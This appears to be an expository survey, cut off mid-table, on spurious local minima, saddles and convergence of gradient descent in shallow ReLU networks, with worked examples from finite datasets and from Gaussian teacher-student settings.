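# Spurious local minima and global convergence in training shallow ReLU networks with gradient descent

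## What does it mean for a small ReLU network to get stuck?

A shallow neural network has one layer of hidden units between its input and its output. Each hidden unit, or neuron, computes a single number from the input, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these numbers. In a ReLU network the neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Contemporary networks are too complex for the available mathematics, so, as Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, explains, much of the theory of training starts with these small ones. With n neurons the network is

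f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙ·x)

The vector wᵢ holds neuron i's input weights, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, aᵢ is the neuron's output weight, and n is the network's width. Each neuron returns zero on one side of a plane through the origin, and on the other side its value increases linearly with distance from the plane. The vector wᵢ points in the direction of steepest increase. Many papers fix every output weight at 1 and train only the input weights. The formula has no constant term, but appending a 1 to every input supplies one.

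Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is half the squared error. For a list of inputs xₖ with targets yₖ,

L = ½ Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ)²

The ½ cancels the 2 that appears on differentiating and doesn't affect where the minima are. It does halve the reported loss, and not all papers include it. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) omits it, so readers must halve its losses to compare them with those in most other work on the subject. Some papers also average the loss over the examples while others sum it, which makes a fivefold difference when there are five examples.

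Training gets stuck when it arrives at weights that no small adjustment improves, although better weights exist somewhere else.

### Going downhill

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent repeats the step θ → θ − h∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together and h is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one or a few random examples, which takes much less computation per step when the training set is large. Gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), is the limit of infinitely small steps and traces a smooth curve. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (Makridakis, 2026) describes gradient descent as the explicit Euler method, the simplest scheme for solving a differential equation, applied to gradient flow. Theorists often prove results for the flow because it is easier to analyze. *Gradient Descent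 on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) points out that, under suitable conditions, SGD follows the same curve as its steps shrink.

All three methods use only the gradient of the loss at the current weights. Where the gradient is zero, exact gradient descent and gradient flow stop, even if the loss is lower elsewhere.

### Minima, saddles and the Hessian

A critical point, or stationary point, is a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of the different kinds of minimum. A global minimum has the lowest loss of any setting. A local minimum has a loss no larger than that of any nearby setting, and it is spurious if it is not also a global minimum. A local minimum is strict if every nearby setting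 has a larger loss, and flat if some nearby settings have the same loss. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises to either side and falls away ahead.

The standard way to tell these apart is to check the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions. If the slope is zero and every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a strict local minimum. If any eigenvalue is negative, the loss decreases in some direction, so the point is not a minimum. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the test is inconclusive.

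On a computer the slope never reaches exactly zero, so applying the test rigorously takes an extra argument, which Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, supply. Suppose the gradient at θ has length at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ > 0, and B bounds the third derivatives nearby. Then a move of length t in any direction changes the loss by at least

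−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

If ε is small enough, there is a short distance t at which this is positive in every direction. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t around θ than at θ itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. If the loss at θ is also too large to fall to zero within distance t, and zero loss is attainable elsewhere, that minimum is spurious.

Because ReLU has a kink at zero, the loss on a finite set of examples can have a kink wherever some wᵢ is exactly perpendicular to some input, and the Hessian need not exist there. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, therefore count a point as stationary if the loss has no negative one-sided slope in any direction. This includes points like the bottom of the V in the graph of |x|. The definition needs to cover kinks because gradient flow often runs into them.

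In their own demonstration, they trained 50 neurons on five examples from tiny starting weights of around 0.000005. The loss fell in stages, with three plateaus. The first two ended when the weights escaped from saddles, after about 42,000 and 152,000 steps. The third was a local minimum, with one group of neurons exactly on a kink. It was still going when the run ended at 500,000 steps, and small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss. A saddle and a local minimum can look the same on a loss curve for a very long time. But gradient descent usually escapes a saddle with a negative Hessian eigenvalue, because any small deviation in the downhill direction grows, while it stays stuck at a local minimum.

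### A list of examples, or a teacher

Research on these traps uses two settings. In one, the network is trained on a finite dataset, as in the formula above and in practice. If training stops at a positive loss in this setting, the result is hard to interpret, because zero loss may be impossible. The dataset may contain the same input twice with different targets, or the network may be too narrow to fit the data.

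The alternative is to let another network produce the targets. The teacher is a fixed network with m neurons, f*(x) = b₁ max(0, v₁·x) + … + bₘ max(0, vₘ·x), and the student is the network under training. The inputs are Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate is an independent draw from the standard bell curve, and the loss is an average over all possible inputs instead of a sum over a few. This is the population loss,

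L = ½ E[(f(x) − f*(x))²]

where E denotes the average. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, zero loss is always attainable. The student can copy each teacher neuron and set the weights of any neurons left over to zero, and it then matches the teacher on every input. So for n ≥ m there is no ambiguity about a halt at positive loss: a local minimum is spurious exactly when its loss is above zero. For a student narrower than the teacher the lowest possible loss may itself be positive.

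Arjevani explains the reason for this setup. A network can fail because it cannot express the answer or because training does not find it, and using a teacher of the same kind as the student rules out the first cause. Averaging over all inputs also rules out problems caused by the choice of training examples. One such problem is a dead neuron, which outputs zero on every training example and so receives no gradient. Under Gaussian inputs, this cannot happen to a neuron with non-zero input weights, because it is active on half of all inputs.

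The population loss also has a formula that people can compute by hand. For two ReLU neurons whose input weights w and v have lengths |w| and |v| and stand at an angle θ, the average product of their outputs is

|w| |v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

Multiplying out the square in the loss leaves only terms of this kind, so with the output weights fixed, the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) gave the corresponding formula for the gradient and used it to look for critical points. Much of the later theory relies on the same calculation.

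### Two senses of "overparameterised"

"Overparameterised" has two meanings, and confusing them makes results look contradictory. In teacher-student work, a student is overparameterised if it has more neurons than the teacher, such as 18 neurons to the teacher's 17. Practitioners more often mean that the network has many more weights than training examples. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) draw this distinction in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, and argue that comparing with the teacher is natural when the complexity of the target is known.

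A network can be large relative to its data without having more neurons than a teacher, and vice versa. The population loss covers infinitely many inputs, so no student trained on it is large relative to the data, however many extra neurons it has. The network that Wu and colleagues trained had 50 neurons, each with two input weights and one output weight, which makes 150 weights for five examples. It was clearly large relative to its data, but it still ended in a local minimum. That run had no teacher, so the number of extra neurons is undefined.

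### Symmetries

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry as a reversible change of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Shallow ReLU networks have two symmetries that matter for training.

Reordering the neurons, each with its own weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the output is a sum over the neurons. A minimum with n different neurons is therefore one of n! equivalent minima (720 for six neurons).

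Reordering the student's neurons doesn't change its output, and this alone prevents the loss from being convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Suppose the teacher has two perpendicular neurons v₁ and v₂ of length 1, and all output weights are fixed at 1. The students (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁) both have zero loss. Halfway between them, both student neurons equal (v₁ + v₂)/2, and the output is max(0, v₁·x + v₂·x). This is correct if v₁·x and v₂·x have the same sign. If the signs differ, the output is off by the smaller of the two magnitudes. The loss at the midpoint is ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, but it would be zero if the loss were convex.

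Lengthening both neurons from 0.71 to about 0.76 leads to a nearby saddle, where the gradient is zero and the loss is about 0.089. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove that points of this kind always have a downhill direction. In their analysis, training escapes as the two neurons separate and turn towards different teacher neurons. The pattern is not limited to two neurons. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths between equivalent global minima that pass through a saddle.

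An extra student neuron connects zero-loss solutions that would otherwise be separate. In the example, a student with three neurons can start at (v₁, v₂, 0) and gradually move v₁ from the first neuron to the third. The loss stays at zero because two parallel neurons of lengths s and 1 − s add up to one of length 1. Moving v₂ to the first neuron and then v₁ to the second in the same way gives (v₂, v₁, 0). *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves a general version, in which one extra neuron per layer joins all the separate copies of a zero-loss solution into a single connected set.

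Rescaling, the other symmetry, exists only when the output weights are trainable. Multiplying a neuron's input weights wᵢ by a positive number c and dividing its output weight aᵢ by c doesn't change the network's output, because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z). Only the direction of wᵢ and the product aᵢ|wᵢ| therefore affect the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling symmetry fails for activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, whereas permutation symmetry holds for all of them.

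A ReLU network with trainable output weights has no strict minimum, except possibly where a neuron's weights are all zero. Each active neuron contributes a curve of equal loss through the minimum, and the Hessian, where it exists, has a zero eigenvalue along that curve. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this by describing each neuron by the direction of its input weights wᵢ and the product aᵢ|wᵢ|, where aᵢ is its output weight. They prove that local minima and spurious minima in one description correspond to those in the other, provided no input weight vector is zero.

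Rescaling also constrains the path of training. The loss does not change along the rescaling curve, so the gradient must be perpendicular to it, which gives w·∂L/∂w − a ∂L/∂a = 0 for every neuron. Under gradient flow, |w|² − a² therefore keeps its starting value. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) shows that, in networks with a single output, a neuron whose output weight starts out larger in magnitude than its input weight vector can never change the sign of that output weight, because passing through zero would require |w|² to be negative. Depending on the starting weights, this can put the global minimum out of reach. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so it conserves |w|² − a² only approximately.

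### The puzzle

For a model that is linear in its weights, the squared loss is convex, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to the global minimum from any starting point. A neural network lacks this guarantee because, as Bach and Chizat observe, its loss is convex in the network's output but not in its weights. Makridakis adds that a local minimum in the weights need not be a local minimum among the functions the network can represent. A better function may then be arbitrarily close to the current one, even though the weights that produce it are far from the current weights.

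General theory then guarantees only that gradient descent will approach a stationary point. *Learning one hidden layer neural networks with landscape design* (2018) lists bad local minima among the known problems with the ordinary squared loss.

The permutation copies add to the difficulty because, as *Learning one hidden layer neural networks with landscape design* points out, they give any loss of this type an exponential number of isolated minima.

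Yet training often reaches zero loss. Safran and Shamir, Arjevani, and Huang and colleagues all start from the observation that simple gradient methods train networks successfully in practice, even though the problem is non-convex. Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist for teachers of 6 to 20 perpendicular neurons, even when the student has the same width and could fit the teacher perfectly. In these cases, the success of training can't be explained by every local minimum being an equivalent perfect solution. Their proof stops at 20 neurons, but they expect larger teachers to have such minima too.

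## How do local minima arise when the training data are a fixed list of examples?

On a finite dataset, whether a ReLU network gets trapped in a local minimum depends mostly on which neurons are active on which examples. A neuron with input weights w is active on an example x if w·x > 0 and outputs zero otherwise. The activation pattern specifies whether each neuron is active on each example.

While the pattern stays the same, each max(0, wᵢ·xₖ) either stays equal to wᵢ·xₖ or stays zero. With the output weights fixed, the network's outputs on the examples then depend linearly on the input weights, and the loss is a convex quadratic, as in linear regression. The whole loss is made up of such pieces, which meet where some wᵢ is perpendicular to some xₖ. For instance, ten examples in the plane give ten border lines through the origin, which divide the possible weights of one neuron into 20 wedges.

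Each quadratic has a lowest point, or a flat set of lowest points. If these all lie outside the piece, training reaches a border and continues on a different quadratic. A lowest point inside the piece is a local minimum of the whole loss, even if the loss is lower on other pieces.

### Two examples, worked through

Take the one-dimensional inputs 1 and −1, with targets 1 and 2, and a network of n neurons with output weights fixed at 1:

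f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + … + max(0, wₙx)

A neuron with a positive weight is active only on the input 1, and a neuron with a negative weight only on −1. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and Q the sum of the magnitudes of the negative ones. Then f(1) = P, f(−1) = Q, and the loss is

L = ½(P − 1)² + ½(Q − 2)²

Under gradient flow, every positive weight grows at the rate 1 − P and every negative weight grows in magnitude at the rate 2 − Q. If the starting weights are small, both rates are positive, so every weight moves away from zero and keeps its sign, and the initial signs therefore determine the outcome.

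| Starting signs | Final f(1) | Final f(−1) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All negative | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If each weight's initial sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all n weights start positive with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and all start negative with the same probability. For n ≥ 2, training gets stuck with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 50% for two neurons and 6.25% for five. Each extra neuron halves this probability, but the two traps exist at every width.

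With two or more neurons, a path leads out of these traps along which the loss never rises. Suppose two neurons have stopped at weights (½, ½), with loss 2. Moving the weights along (½ − s, ½ + s) keeps P at 1 and the loss at 2 until they reach (0, 1). From there the first weight can turn negative, and the loss falls to zero. Gradient descent never takes this path because the gradient is zero along the whole flat part.

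The outcome also depends on the weights starting small. If they start at 3 and 0.1, P is 3.1, which is too large, so both weights shrink at the same speed. The second soon becomes negative and begins to fit the other example. This run ends at zero loss even though both weights started positive.

### Silent neurons and unseen examples

The gradient for a neuron's input weights is

∂L/∂wᵢ = aᵢ Σ (f(xₖ) − yₖ) xₖ

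where the sum runs only over the examples on which the neuron is active. For a dead neuron the sum is empty. Its output weight gets no gradient either, and in a shallow network nothing else can revive it, because the inputs it receives never change. Without a constant term, a neuron can be dead only if all the examples lie on one side of some plane through the origin. With a constant term, a sufficiently negative constant silences a neuron on any finite dataset.

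A trap does not require dead neurons. In the two-point example, every neuron with a non-zero weight is active on one of the two inputs, so none of these neurons is dead. The trap at loss 2 arises because no neuron is active on the input −1. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, describe training examples like this one as lying in the model's blind spot. The error on them is large, but it contributes nothing to the gradient of any neuron.

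The extreme case is a network whose neurons are all silent on all the data. Its output is then a constant, and training can only move that constant to the average target. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that this is a local minimum, and that better weights exist if the layer has at least three neurons and some input has an average target different from the overall average. Their proof builds a tent from three neurons. For a number t that measures position along some direction,

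max(0, t + 1) − 2 max(0, t) + max(0, t − 1)

equals 1 at t = 0 and 0 wherever |t| ≥ 1. With a suitable direction and scale, the tent covers one input and misses all the others, so the network can correct its output there without disturbing the rest. Silent networks also occupy a lot of room. Christof and Kowalczyk (2023), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training*, show that among networks with M parameters these minima form a set of dimension at least M − 1. The only equation they have to satisfy is the one that fixes the output constant.

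A ReLU neuron can get stuck at a spurious local minimum if it starts out inactive on some training examples. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a single neuron with output max(0, w·x), trained on linearly independent inputs. Gradient descent can stop only where, on each example, the neuron either outputs zero or fits the label exactly. Once the set of active examples stops changing, training is ordinary linear regression on those examples only. For random inputs of very high dimension, they prove that a small initialization with w·x positive on every example leads to a global minimum with high probability.

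Without that condition the guarantee fails, and their counterexample needs only two examples. Both targets are positive, the neuron starts slightly active on x₂ and slightly inactive on x₁, and x₁·x₂ is negative. In a two-dimensional version, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−½, 1) both have target 1, and w starts at (−0.1, 0.05). Only x₂ is active, so every update adds a positive multiple of x₂ to w. This raises w·x₂ from 0.1 to its target of 1, but it also lowers w·x₁ from −0.1 to −0.46. Training ends at loss ½, although w = (1, 1.5) fits both examples.

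Along the straight line from this trap to the perfect solution, the loss stays at ½ until w·x₁ reaches zero, and then it falls. Lai and colleagues report simulations with random initialization in which a positive-target example that starts silent stays silent. For two independent Gaussian inputs, x₁·x₂ is negative half the time, so the counterexample does not require unusual data.

*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) gives a similar result for classification with the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. At any local minimum, every example with a positive loss lies on the silent side of every active neuron. One remedy is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so that no neuron is completely silent. With the squared loss, however, leaky ReLU networks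 can still have spurious local minima.

### Traps in which every neuron is active

A network can also get stuck because its neurons respond to too much. Consider three inputs in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with targets 0, 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit them exactly:

f(x) = 2 max(0, 3x₂) − 2 max(0, 3x₂ − x₁)

Now suppose both neurons are active on all three inputs. The network is then linear on the data, and it stays linear after any small change to the weights. The best linear function, (x₁ + x₂)/3, outputs ⅓ on all three inputs, giving a loss of ⅓. Any weights in this region that produce this function are a local minimum, because a better fit requires a bend between the examples, and no small change to the weights creates one.

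This dataset comes from Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, who use it to show that spurious minima can occur even when a perfect fit exists. For ReLU and leaky ReLU they prove a much more general theorem. It requires four things:

- the network has one output and at least two hidden neurons;
- the activation is ReLU, leaky ReLU or another function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, with unequal slopes;
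- the inputs are all different;
- no linear function plus a constant fits the targets exactly.

Under these conditions there are infinitely many spurious local minima whose loss equals that of the best linear fit. The construction generalizes the three-point example. One neuron computes the best linear fit plus a constant large enough to keep it active on every example, and the output constant subtracts the added amount. The other neurons are also active on every example but have zero output weights. Small parameter changes leave the network linear on the data, so they cannot reduce the loss below that of the best linear fit.

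To show that better weights exist, Yun and colleagues sort the examples by their predicted values and cut the list in two. The errors of a least-squares fit add up to zero, so if the errors in the lower group add up to S, those in the upper group add up to −S. Two neurons can shift the predictions of the two groups by a small γ in opposite directions, which changes the loss by about −2γS. If S isn't zero, γ can be given the sign that lowers the loss. They use a separate argument for datasets where S is zero for every cut.

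Most real datasets meet the conditions. Even an arbitrarily small difference between the activation's slopes on the two sides of zero introduces these minima in an otherwise linear network. Extra neurons do not remove them, because there is always a region of weights in which every neuron is active on every example. Christof and Kowalczyk extend the result to deep networks, to many other losses, and to any continuous activation that has a straight segment and isn't a polynomial. They also show that the set of spurious minima has dimension at least M − d − 1 for a network with d inputs and M parameters. A network with two neurons and one input has seven parameters, including the constants, so the set is at least five-dimensional.

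According to *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019), wide networks trained on one or two examples have no bad local minima if the activation meets certain requirements, but almost all networks trained on more than two examples have them. ReLU does not meet these requirements. For example, if the only training example has a positive target and every neuron initially outputs zero on it, training cannot begin.

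Świrszcz and colleagues give examples between these extremes, where each neuron covers some of the data. They use one-dimensional inputs, and their networks have trainable output weights and constants. In the first, two neurons face six points that form two clusters:

| Input | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

The function max(0, 1 − 5x) − max(0, x − 8) − 1 fits all six points. (The paper prints the second neuron's input weight as −1, but the fit requires +1.) Training can instead stop at max(0, 13/3 − 3x) − max(0, x − 10) − 3, which fits the right-hand cluster exactly and the left-hand one with the best straight line, for a loss of 4/3. The left-hand cluster needs a kink between 0 and 1, but the first neuron's kink is at about 1.44, to the right of the whole cluster. Both neurons of the perfect solution here output zero at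 x = 1, where the output constant alone gives the correct value.

Their next example changes the first and last targets to 3 and −6 and uses three neurons. One local minimum has two neurons on the right-hand cluster and one on the left, with a loss of 1/3. Another has one on the right and two on the left, with a loss of 1/12. Three neurons can fit the data perfectly, with 4 max(0, ½ − x) − max(0, 11 − x) − 2 max(0, x − 4.5) + 9. At both minima, the neurons on each cluster fit it as well as that many neurons can, and no small step moves a neuron from one cluster to the other.

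### Does gradient descent reach these points?

A proof that a local minimum exists does not show that training ends there. Świrszcz and colleagues tested how often training succeeds on "flattened XOR", a four-point classification task with (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) in one class and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) in the other. From random starts, gradient descent reached zero training error in 16% of runs with two ReLU neurons, 66% with four and 86% with seven. With sigmoid neurons, which are smooth and never output exactly zero, it succeeded in 62% of runs with two neurons and in every run with three or more. The ReLU networks that failed were almost linear near the data, much like the networks at the local minima described by Yun and colleagues.

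Holzmüller (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks*, proves that gradient descent can reach the linear-fit minima with high probability when the inputs are one-dimensional and a widely used random initialisation sets all constant terms to zero. Every neuron's kink then starts at x = 0. If the best-fitting lines for the positive and the negative inputs both pass through the origin, the network settles on those lines before any kink reaches a data point. With a small enough step size, the probability of this tends to 1 as the network gets wider.

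One illustration has targets −1, 2, −1 at the inputs −3, −2, −1 and targets 1, −2, 1 at the inputs 1, 2, 3. The best-fitting line on each side of zero is y = 0. A network of 16 neurons converged towards this line, with a loss of 6, although five neurons can fit the points exactly. The condition on the two lines is special, but the result rules out any general claim that gradient descent avoids these minima.

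### How many minima can one neuron have?

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, construct datasets of N examples in d dimensions on which a single neuron has ⌊N/d⌋ᵈ local minima, where ⌊N/d⌋ is N/d rounded down. Ten examples in two dimensions give 25 local minima. Their neuron uses the logistic function, which levels off at 0 and 1, with the squared loss. The proof requires the loss to be bounded as a function of the weights, so it does not cover ReLU.

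Boundedness makes each example's error flat for large weights. In one dimension, a new example can therefore add a dip where the loss from the others is already flat, so N examples can produce N minima. In d dimensions, the construction places N/d examples on each coordinate axis. The loss is then a sum of separate one-dimensional losses, and every combination of their minima is a minimum of the total loss.

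The second step also works for ReLU if the two-point example is placed on each axis, so that the input +1 has target 1 and the input −1 has target 2. For a single neuron with its output weight fixed at 1, each coordinate of w can settle at 1, contributing 2 to the loss, or at −2, contributing 0.5. The 2d examples therefore produce 2ᵈ strict local minima, only one of which is global. Gradient descent from a small random start, whose coordinates have independent signs that are positive or negative with equal probability, reaches the global minimum with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is less than 0.1% for ten dimensions.

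No single neuron can fit these datasets exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that a logistic neuron has no spurious local minima when an exact fit exists. This result does not extend to ReLU, since the neuron in the example of Lai and colleagues gets stuck even though it could fit both points.

### Worst-case hardness

Finding the best weights can be hard for any algorithm, not just gradient descent. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimizing the squared error of even one ReLU neuron is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP. If one neuron can fit the data exactly, linear programming finds the weights quickly. For any fixed number of neurons, two or more, the problem is NP-hard even when an exact fit exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese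 and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training remains NP-hard for two-dimensional inputs if the number of neurons can grow with the dataset.

So unless P = NP, gradient descent cannot reach the global minimum in polynomial time on every dataset. This doesn't imply that typical datasets are hard. The two-dimensional proof uses points arranged so that an exact fit would solve a logic puzzle, and there is no reason to expect real data to have that structure. The hardness results also don't cover networks with at least as many neurons as examples, which can fit the data exactly if no input appears with two different targets.

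If the input dimension d and the number of neurons k are both fixed, the running time of an exact algorithm grows roughly as Nᵈᵏ, where N is the number of examples. The algorithm tries every activation pattern and solves a convex problem for each one. For ReLU networks of general architecture, *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) describes the constant-size case as a prominent open question. Froese and Hertrich note that suitable assumptions about the data distribution can often overcome this kind of hardness.

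## Can a network of one or two neurons get stuck when a perfect solution of the same size exists?

A single ReLU neuron can get stuck on a small dataset even when it could fit every example, as Lai and colleagues showed with two points. With Gaussian inputs, gradient flow takes a one-neuron student to its teacher from almost every starting point. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved the same for two neurons, provided that the teacher's weight vectors have equal lengths and are at most 90 degrees apart. Two neurons that start with small weights still stall near a saddle on the way to the teacher.

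### The loss in terms of lengths and angles

Recall that under Gaussian inputs, two ReLU neurons whose input weights w and v stand at an angle θ have an average product of |w| |v| g(θ), where

g(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived this expression as a measure of similarity between two inputs, by averaging over infinitely many neurons with random Gaussian weights. Weights and inputs play the same role in w·x, so the same integral also covers two fixed neurons and a random input. Their definition has an extra factor of 2, so their result has π in the denominator instead of 2π.

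The product of the two outputs depends only on the part of x in the plane of w and v. Suppose that part has length ρ and makes an angle φ with w. Both neurons are active when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2. The product is then |w| |v| ρ² cos φ cos(φ − θ), and it is zero for all other φ. The average of ρ² is 2 and all directions are equally likely, so the average product is |w| |v|/π times the integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) over that range. The integral equals ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ), which gives the formula.

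The function g falls steadily from ½ at 0 degrees, through 1/2π (about 0.159) at 90 degrees, to zero at 180 degrees, where the two neurons are never active on the same input. Multiplying out the square in the population loss gives

L = ½ Σ |wᵢ| |wⱼ| g(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ |wᵢ| |vⱼ| g(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σ |vᵢ| |vⱼ| g(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where g(w, v) means g of the angle between w and v, and each sum runs over all pairs. The middle sum lowers the loss when student neurons point along teacher neurons. The first sum raises it when student neurons point the same way as each other. The last sum is a constant.

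### One neuron

For one student neuron of length r, at an angle θ to a teacher of length 1, the loss is r²/4 − r g(θ) + ¼. Gradient flow then obeys

dr/dt = g(θ) − r/2

dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ / (2πr)

The angle always shrinks unless it is exactly 0 or 180 degrees. The length r cannot reach zero, because g(θ) is positive at every angle below 180 degrees, which makes r grow whenever it is small. The student therefore turns to the teacher's direction and reaches length 1. The only exceptions are a student that starts at zero and one that starts exactly opposite the teacher, which shrinks towards zero. A random start has zero probability of being either one.

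*Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) examines how far this depends on the inputs being Gaussian. It proves that, for a ReLU neuron, its angle to the teacher never grows under any spherically symmetric input distribution, one that is the same in every direction. If the inputs are also spread out around the origin, gradient flow from an ordinary random start reaches the teacher, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the input dimension d.

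Some assumption about the inputs is needed to rule out getting stuck. Yehudai and Shamir construct a distribution with one input on each of the d coordinate axes, and a teacher that is active on all of them. The student's output on each input depends on only one of its weights. If that weight starts with the wrong sign, the output is zero and the weight never changes. For any initialization that draws the weights independently, the signs of the inputs can be chosen so that the student initially outputs zero on each one with probability at least ½.

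With probability at least 1 − e^(−d/8), the neuron then outputs zero on at least a quarter of the inputs throughout training. (The paper prints d/4 in the exponent, but the inequality it uses gives d/8.) The loss never falls below 1/(8d), a quarter of the loss of a neuron that always outputs zero. With 100 inputs, the chance of avoiding this outcome is below 0.0004%. The neuron still gets stuck if the single points are replaced with small clouds of inputs.

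The failure comes from inputs concentrated in a few separate places, so their positive result requires spread. In the plane of w and v, the inputs must have at least a certain density everywhere within some distance of the origin. The argument considers the distance between student and teacher. Under gradient flow, half the squared distance shrinks at the rate

∇L·(w − v) = E[(max(0, w·x) − max(0, v·x)) (w·x − v·x)], averaged over inputs with w·x > 0 and counting the others as zero

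ReLU never decreases, so the two factors never have opposite signs, and the distance between student and teacher never grows under any input distribution. It can stop shrinking, as in the example with inputs on the axes. If the inputs are spread out, this can happen only when the student points opposite the teacher. Otherwise, some inputs activate both neurons and reveal any difference between them.

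If the student's weights start closer to the teacher's weights than the origin is, they stay within that distance. The angle between the two therefore stays below 90 degrees, and the student converges exponentially fast. Very small random weights meet this condition almost half the time, so the argument gives a success probability close to ½ for gradient flow, gradient descent and SGD, if the inputs are also bounded. The remaining starts may well succeed too, but this argument does not cover them.

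A proof based on the angle between the neuron and the teacher would not settle the question. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent on two-dimensional Gaussian inputs centered at (0, 1) rather than the origin, with the teacher at (1, 0). In two runs, started at (−1, 1) and (−1, 0.5), the angle grew at first. A third run started at (−1, 0), directly opposite the teacher. Across the runs the angle apparently took every value up to 180 degrees, but training still reached the teacher.

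### Two neurons: no traps up to 90 degrees

With two neurons, each student neuron's best direction depends on the other's. Yuandong Tian began to analyze this case in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*. Tian conjectured that a function of one teacher direction and two student directions is positive when the teacher direction lies between the two students and negative when it lies outside. A search over a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 points found no counterexample.

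If the conjecture holds, two student neurons that lie in the teacher's plane and point in different directions cannot form a critical point if both lie between the teacher neurons or both lie outside them. Tian left open the case where exactly one teacher neuron lies between the students. Li and colleagues credit Tian with the broader conjecture that the two-neuron loss has no spurious local minima.

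Wu, Luo and Lee (2018), in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, reported that all local minima are global. According to Li and colleagues, the proof assumes that the teacher neurons are perpendicular and that the student weights have length 1, though ordinary training doesn't restrict the weights' length. In Safran and Shamir's experiments without that restriction, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum with fewer than six neurons, the smallest width at which they proved that spurious local minima exist.

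Li and colleagues consider a teacher with two neurons of length 1 at an angle α of at most 90 degrees, with all output weights equal to 1 and Gaussian inputs in two or more dimensions. They prove that every critical point at which both student weight vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle. Their theorem does not restrict the lengths of the student weight vectors or rely on a numerical check.

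The proof reduces the problem to two planar cases and solves both completely. Where the gradient is zero, the students' components outside the teacher's plane must be parallel, so the two students and two teachers fit in three dimensions. If either student lies outside the teacher's plane, both must lie in the plane spanned by the bisector of the teacher directions and one direction perpendicular to the teacher's plane.

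The saddles fall into four families. Let u be the unit vector along the bisector, and let r₊ = 4g(α/2) and r₋ = 4g(π − α/2). The losses below come from the closed formula for perpendicular teacher neurons, where r₊ = 1.511 and r₋ = 0.097.

| Student weights at the saddle | Loss at 90° |
|---|---|
| Both along u, with lengths adding up to r₊ | 0.089 |
| Both opposite to u, with lengths adding up to r₋ | 0.657 |
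| One along u with length r₊, the other opposite to u with length r₋ | 0.086 |
| Mirror images on either side of the teacher's plane, each 28.9° from u and 0.847 long | 0.074 |

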